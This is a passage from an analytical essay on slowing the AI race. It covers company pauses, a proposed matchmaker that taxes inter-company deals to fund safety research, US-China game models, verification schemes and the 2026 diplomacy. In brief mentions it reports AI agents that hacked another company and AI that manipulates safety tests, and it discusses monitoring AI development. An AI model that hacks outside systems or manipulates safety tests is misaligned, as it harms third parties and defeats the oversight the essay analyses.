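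Secrecy makes it hard to check whether a company is keeping its word. A developer can't easily prove to a rival that it is doing its safety work without also revealing its methods and the size of its lead, and in the race model, rivals' knowledge of that lead can make things worse. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. An evaluator could then confirm that a company is being careful without telling its rivals what it has built. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators without waiting for other companies, though the evaluators can only reveal a broken promise, not punish it.

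The companies also don't know which systems are dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most people broke their pledges when they didn't know where the danger point was, and a contract tied to an unknown level of AI capability could have the same weakness. One alternative is to limit something outsiders can measure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Such a cap would avoid arguments about whether a model is safe enough, but it would restrict harmless research too.

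### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

Kapelko proposed in June 2026 to fund AI safety by lowering the transaction costs of cooperation between AI companies. The companies could gain by sharing computing power, data and some discoveries, but finding a suitable exchange, protecting trade secrets and checking compliance cost too much for two rivals to manage alone. Companies that chose to take part would use a trusted matchmaker, which would arrange the deals cheaply, charge a fee and spend it on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

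Suppose two companies worth 50 each can raise their combined value by 10% through a deal, a gain of 10. If arranging the deal themselves would cost 12, they won't do it. They will use a matchmaker if its fee is below 10.

The deal itself makes the world less safe, because it speeds up both companies and leaves less time for safety research. The fee is supposed to equal this harm, like a tax on pollution. In Kapelko's formula, it is

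*r* = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*,

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. The last factor is the time by which the deal brings the release of a powerful AI forward, with *k* − 1 the proportional gain from the deal and *μ* the companies' growth rate. The first factor is how much one more year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe AI, given that research lasts *τ* years and makes progress at rate *λ*. If the companies grow by 20% a year, the deal saves one year. With *λ* = 0.1, *τ* = 5 and a disaster loss of 100, the fee is about 6.1, so the companies agree and keep 3.9 between them.

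If the money makes safety research productive enough, the harmful range in Tan's model disappears. In the earlier example, that would require the chance of a safe AI to rise from 80% to 95%.

Kapelko also has a partial answer to the circularity problem. Many institutions are useless until enough members have joined, but here the first deal pays for some research. The matchmaker can then threaten to exclude companies from later deals if they bypass it.

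Kapelko acknowledges two weak points in the proposal. First, if the fee is too low, the matchmaker speeds up the race. Second, some safety research also makes AI more capable, and if too much of the money goes into such research, each new deal does more harm than good.

The mechanism raises money only when the danger is moderate. If the loss in the example is 200 instead of 100, the correct fee rises to about 12.1, which is more than the deal is worth. The companies then make no deal, which is the right outcome for that deal but leaves the matchmaker with nothing to spend on safety. To set the fee, the matchmaker would have to know *D*, which nobody does. A body that helps the largest AI companies pool their resources would also attract the attention of competition authorities.

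### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading companies develop a coordinated way to pause, while OpenAI argued for a different approach (The Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, and Anthropic stopped some of its own training to improve monitoring (Axios, 2026).

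Endorsements followed on 12 September. Amodei's essay set out three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to admit evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would need government support. The third was coordination between governments.

The US government offered a milder measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord resembles the shallow treaties Barrett described.

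Anthropic later went further on its own when Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that it is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

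Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

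| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

The pauses are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, which predicts no restraint at all, but they are not much evidence against the race models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts that a leading company will give up part of its lead for safety. With public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.6.

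Both companies also had their own reasons to slow down. OpenAI's agents had just hacked another company. Anthropic wanted to prevent the theft of its next model, which would have hurt it badly. Amodei adds that responsible practices attract recruits, and that other companies copy those practices when they lose candidates over them. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, some caution is in a company's own interest, much as each state in the smooth climate example makes a tenth of the ideal cut for its own benefit. The evidence for a race to the top is mostly Amodei's account of his own company.

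A unilateral pause could still matter as a signal. In the assurance game above, a developer that is 60% sure of its rival's caution will race, and one that is 80% sure will not. A delay that sacrifices progress is more convincing than a promise, but losing only two or three days of progress may not reassure a doubtful rival much. A company would give stronger evidence of caution by slowing down while it was behind, or by keeping to a slower pace after its rivals had refused to match it.

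## Agreements between governments on AI

A law that slowed every American AI company would not bind developers in China. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites this answer in arguing for better ways for one party to verify that another is keeping an agreement.

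An AI system that escaped human control could do damage in any country. Protection from such a system is therefore a public good for states, like a stable climate. But AI differs from the climate in ways that affect how hard it is for states to agree.

### How AI differs from the atmosphere

| | Atmosphere | Advanced AI | Agreement on AI is... |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive states** | About 20 large emitters | Mainly the United States and China | Easier |
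| **Value of a lead** | States gain nothing by out-emitting a rival | A lead may bring military and economic power | Harder |
| **Visibility of cheating** | Satellites can spot a coal plant at work | Satellites can spot a large data center but not what its computers are doing | Harder |
| **Speed** | Damage builds up over decades | Capabilities can change within months | Mostly harder |
| **Reversibility** | Warming lasts for centuries but comes on slowly | A lost race or an escaped system may be impossible to reverse | Harder, though also more valuable |
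| **Concentration of inputs** | Many countries produce fossil fuels | A few companies make the most advanced chips | Easier |

Having only a few decisive states is a big advantage in reaching agreements on AI. The United States and China form a single pair, while the members of the United Nations form more than 18,000 pairs. Each country is also pivotal, because a slowdown by one achieves little if the other races ahead. This advantage may not last, because developers elsewhere could catch up if both countries slowed down, just as new fleets arrive when a fish stock recovers.

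The value of a lead is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI developers, with these payoffs:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This government restrains** | 5 | 0 |
| **This government races** | 8 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the governments face the same choice again and again, and each threatens to race forever once the other cheats, both will hold back as long as their discount factor *δ* is at least 0.5. But suppose each government also dislikes its rival's success, and subtracts a fraction *w* of the rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth only 5(1 − *w*) and mutual racing 2(1 − *w*), while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 8. The condition becomes

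*δ* ≥ (3 + 5*w*) / (6 + 2*w*).

At *w* = 0.5, the governments need a discount factor of about 0.79 to hold back. At *w* = 1, they care only about being ahead, so a rival's gain hurts them as much as an equal gain of their own helps, and they have nothing to bargain over. They would need a discount factor of 1, so no government that discounts the future at all would hold back.

The speed of AI development leaves governments less time to negotiate, but it also weakens an obstacle that climate treaties face, because a leader who restrains AI this year may still be in office when the benefits arrive. When the consequences are irreversible, an agreement is more valuable, but complying while the other side cheats is also more frightening.

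Governments can count advanced chips more easily because so few companies produce them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because the most advanced AI depends on it. States could track chips as they move, or change the chips' design to make their use easier to monitor.

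### Is the race a single-round game?

Some people doubt that the threat to resume racing can deter cheating on an AI agreement. They think whoever builds the most powerful system first wins permanently, leaving no later chance to punish a cheater.

The two-government example shows what this claim depends on. With *w* = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint forever is worth 50 to each government and racing forever is worth 20. Suppose that in each round of secret racing, a cheater has a chance *p* of gaining a lasting lead, which ends the game and is worth 100 to it. If the rival notices after one round, cheating is worth

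8 + 100*p* + 18(1 − *p*),

which is more than 50 only if *p* is above about 29%. The table gives the highest chance per round at which restraint is still the better choice:

| Rounds before the rival notices | Lasting lead worth 100 | Lasting lead worth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 1% |

The race is therefore a single-round game only if each round is quite likely to be the last, or if the prize is enormous. Slow detection does more harm here than in the climate example, because an undetected cheater has more chances to escape punishment altogether.

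An article in War on the Rocks reaches a similar view by considering a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Such a treaty plausibly suits both if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The article acknowledges that a large enough lead might be decisive.

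Nobody knows how likely it is that a lead in AI would give one country permanent dominance. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn it into permanent dominance. AI could be different if a leading system sped up the research that produces its successor, since a small lead might then grow. The United States and China also deal with each other on tariffs, drugs and Taiwan, so either could punish cheating on an AI agreement in those areas, unless the cheater's lead had made it immune to such pressure.

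### Inspectors, access and trust

The circularity problem is especially clear in verification. Inspection is supposed to take the place of trust, but inspectors need access to data centers, and a government will not grant that access to a rival it distrusts.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centers and sorts them by what they require. Some need little or no access, others need the suspected state's approval, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware.

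If inspections would expose a state's secrets, it may refuse an agreement even when the combined gains exceed the combined losses. In the two-government example, lasting restraint is worth 30 more to each side than lasting competition. Suppose inspections would expose secrets worth 35 to the leading state and 10 to the other. Together the states would gain 60 and lose 45, but the leader would have a net loss of 5, so it would refuse. The other state could compensate the leader, or engineers could develop inspections that reveal less.

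The nuclear powers faced the same problem in the early 1960s, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. They got past the circularity problem by starting with tests they could already detect, but they did not sign a treaty that let inspectors visit each other's missile sites until 1987.

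For AI, the prospects depend a good deal on what an agreement covers. These ratings are rough:

| What an agreement might cover | How a rival could check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location of very large data centers | Satellite images, without access | Fairly high |
| Size of training runs | Inspections or special hardware in declared data centers | Low now, but could become high |
| Safety tests before release | Outside testers who repeat them | Moderate if the developer cooperates |
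| AI in weapons | Inspection of the weapons themselves | Low |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, describes one scheme in which companies would install new hardware in their data centers solely for verification. The two sides would also build another data center, checked by both, to analyze sensitive information without revealing it to either. The report describes much poorer prospects for verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed regulation faces severe political obstacles.

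In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which draws on past cooperation and explains how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check. It describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. The methods vary in maturity, so a treaty could rely on some sooner than others. Shih and colleagues think that finding arrangements the US and China would both accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

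The three approaches have to be combined because each leaves a gap. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues for technical proof over trust in developers. Developers can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography can convince an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. But even a perfect record of one training run does not rule out an undeclared run elsewhere. To rule that out, a rival has to know where the chips are.

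*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares AI with three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, but only with substantial preparation. States would need secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Starting with an incomplete system resembles the step-by-step approach of California's water users and requires less trust at first. One reason for doubt is that AI changes faster than missiles did. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a computing limit that covers every dangerous training run today may miss some in a few years.

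### Agreed brakes

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact under which the two countries could remain rivals. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development. They would not negotiate how fast AI should develop, or try to agree on privacy, censorship or military use.

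Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the rational choice. In the two-government example, a government gains 3 in the round when it cheats. To offset that gain, the penalty must be 6 if its rival has a 50% chance of catching it, and 15 if the chance is only 20%.

It is unclear who would impose the penalty. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of them. This pressure works much better on a small economy than on either of the two largest. The United States and China would mostly have to punish each other, and each would harm itself somewhat by doing so.

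Governments could also find it hard to agree on the warning signs, because nobody knows what share of AI research a machine can safely do. As in the threshold experiments, uncertainty about the danger point would tempt each side to break its pledge. Some of the signs are visible only inside a company, and the signs will probably appear first in the country that is ahead. If only that country slows down, its rival catches up, but if both slow down, the rival stays behind.

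### Pressure on China

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

China's choice about an AI agreement resembles an outsider's choice about joining a climate club. Suppose China expects a payoff of 3 from open competition and 2 from a deal that keeps it behind. It would refuse the deal, but it would sign if American trade restrictions lowered its payoff from competition to 1. Better terms could also persuade it to sign, for example by letting it catch up and raising its payoff from the deal to 4.

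Chips are the obvious target for restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

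But this pressure may weaken with use. Bessent acknowledged that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy at home, and once they can do without American chips, threatening to withhold them will have no effect. The United States is also applying much of this pressure already, without asking for a slowdown in return. To bargain with it, Washington would have to offer to lift restrictions and convince Beijing that it would not bring them back after China had slowed down. Acemoglu described the same credibility problem with a ruler's promises.

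If the leading country proposes a slowdown and backs it with threats, Beijing can easily see it as a way to keep China behind. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), President Xi Jinping wants relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". China can also retaliate, a possibility Nordhaus left out of his climate club. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need, and suspended them after Washington agreed to ease some of its own measures.

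### Staying ahead, or stopping

Others think any restraint would give a rival the lead. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. This is a reasonable argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a mutual agreement that each side can check, which Vance's remark does not rule out.

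A lead in AI protects a country from its rival's AI but not from its own. The lead makes the race safer, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Chinese officials can make Bessent's argument for China, and if both governments act on it, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 5.

At the other extreme, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Because the parties distrust one another, the plan relies heavily on verification, so it needs more access than a pact about warning signs. Under the plan, states would also stop development before they agree on how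 dangerous it is. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, more modestly suggested that the two governments use their September talks to explore slowing the most advanced AI, because safety research needs time above all.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow AI development. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington at first issued no parallel statement.

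Xi visited Washington in September, and this time both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

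Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A warning channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and both sides have an interest in using it, but it doesn't change what each side gains from racing.

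Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said there that AI's harmful elements needed careful management but opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

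Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

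This promise resembles the shallow treaties that Barrett described, because most governments want to control their own weapons anyway. It is the two governments' clearest commitment, even though it concerns military AI, where compliance is hardest to verify. They probably made it because it requires them to give up little.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips continues. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

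In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly started a broader process by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. The panel assesses evidence, and neither body can limit what a state builds. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) identifies the role of the United Nations as a point of disagreement between the two countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global regulation. A forum of nearly 200 states also gives up the main advantage that AI negotiations have over climate negotiations, which is that fewer states need to agree. Its members would matter more, though, if a deal between the two leading countries had to cover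 countries that were catching up.

### Could AI make agreement cheaper?

AI might itself lower transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family whose child has asthma wants to keep diesel fumes off its street. The family's agent announces a price for driving through, and a delivery truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. Through their agents, ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name the price at which they would accept its pollution.

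Some of these savings could carry over to states. In the ten-state example, moving from the five-member treaty to full cooperation is worth 27.5, but negotiating in pairs and monitoring the results would cost 32.5. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each negotiation from 0.5 to 0.05 and halves the cost of monitoring to 5. The total would fall to 7.25, and the states could gain a net 20.25 without first creating a central body. AI agents could search for packages of terms that suit everyone and examine far more satellite images than human analysts can, but states would still have an incentive to free-ride.

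AI might also help with hidden information. An AI model in a data center that both governments had checked could read each side's secrets, report only whether that side had kept the agreement, and then delete everything. This could greatly reduce the leader's loss of 35 from inspections. But both governments would first have to trust the model and the people who trained it, so part of the circularity problem would return.

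Krier proposes a way to deal with people who hold out for an absurd price. Homeowners facing a developer could form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Exaggerating would risk losing the deal without raising anyone's payment. Between governments, this works only if a rejected offer ends the negotiation, and governments can always reopen talks. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite also proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. Smarter negotiators don't remove this limit, because they would still have a reason to bluff.

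Commitment is harder still. Krier acknowledges Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. For enforcement, Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a party forfeits a deposit if it breaks its word. Two governments could try escrow, but the deposit would have to be worth more to each than the chance of a lasting lead in AI, and someone would have to hold it where neither could seize it.

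AI also cannot settle who should give way. China would still object to staying in second place, and the United States to giving up its lead. Making bargaining less burdensome could even prolong the dispute, since in Fearon's model states hold out longer when waiting harms them less.

Krier's agents may also arrive too late to help, because they are a form of artificial general intelligence, which is roughly what a slowdown would be meant to delay. States might therefore need the agreement before they had the tools to negotiate it, which makes Bostrom's concern about timing more serious. Less capable systems can already translate drafts and sort through images, so some transaction costs should fall sooner. But a government may distrust any deal that a rival's better AI helped to design.
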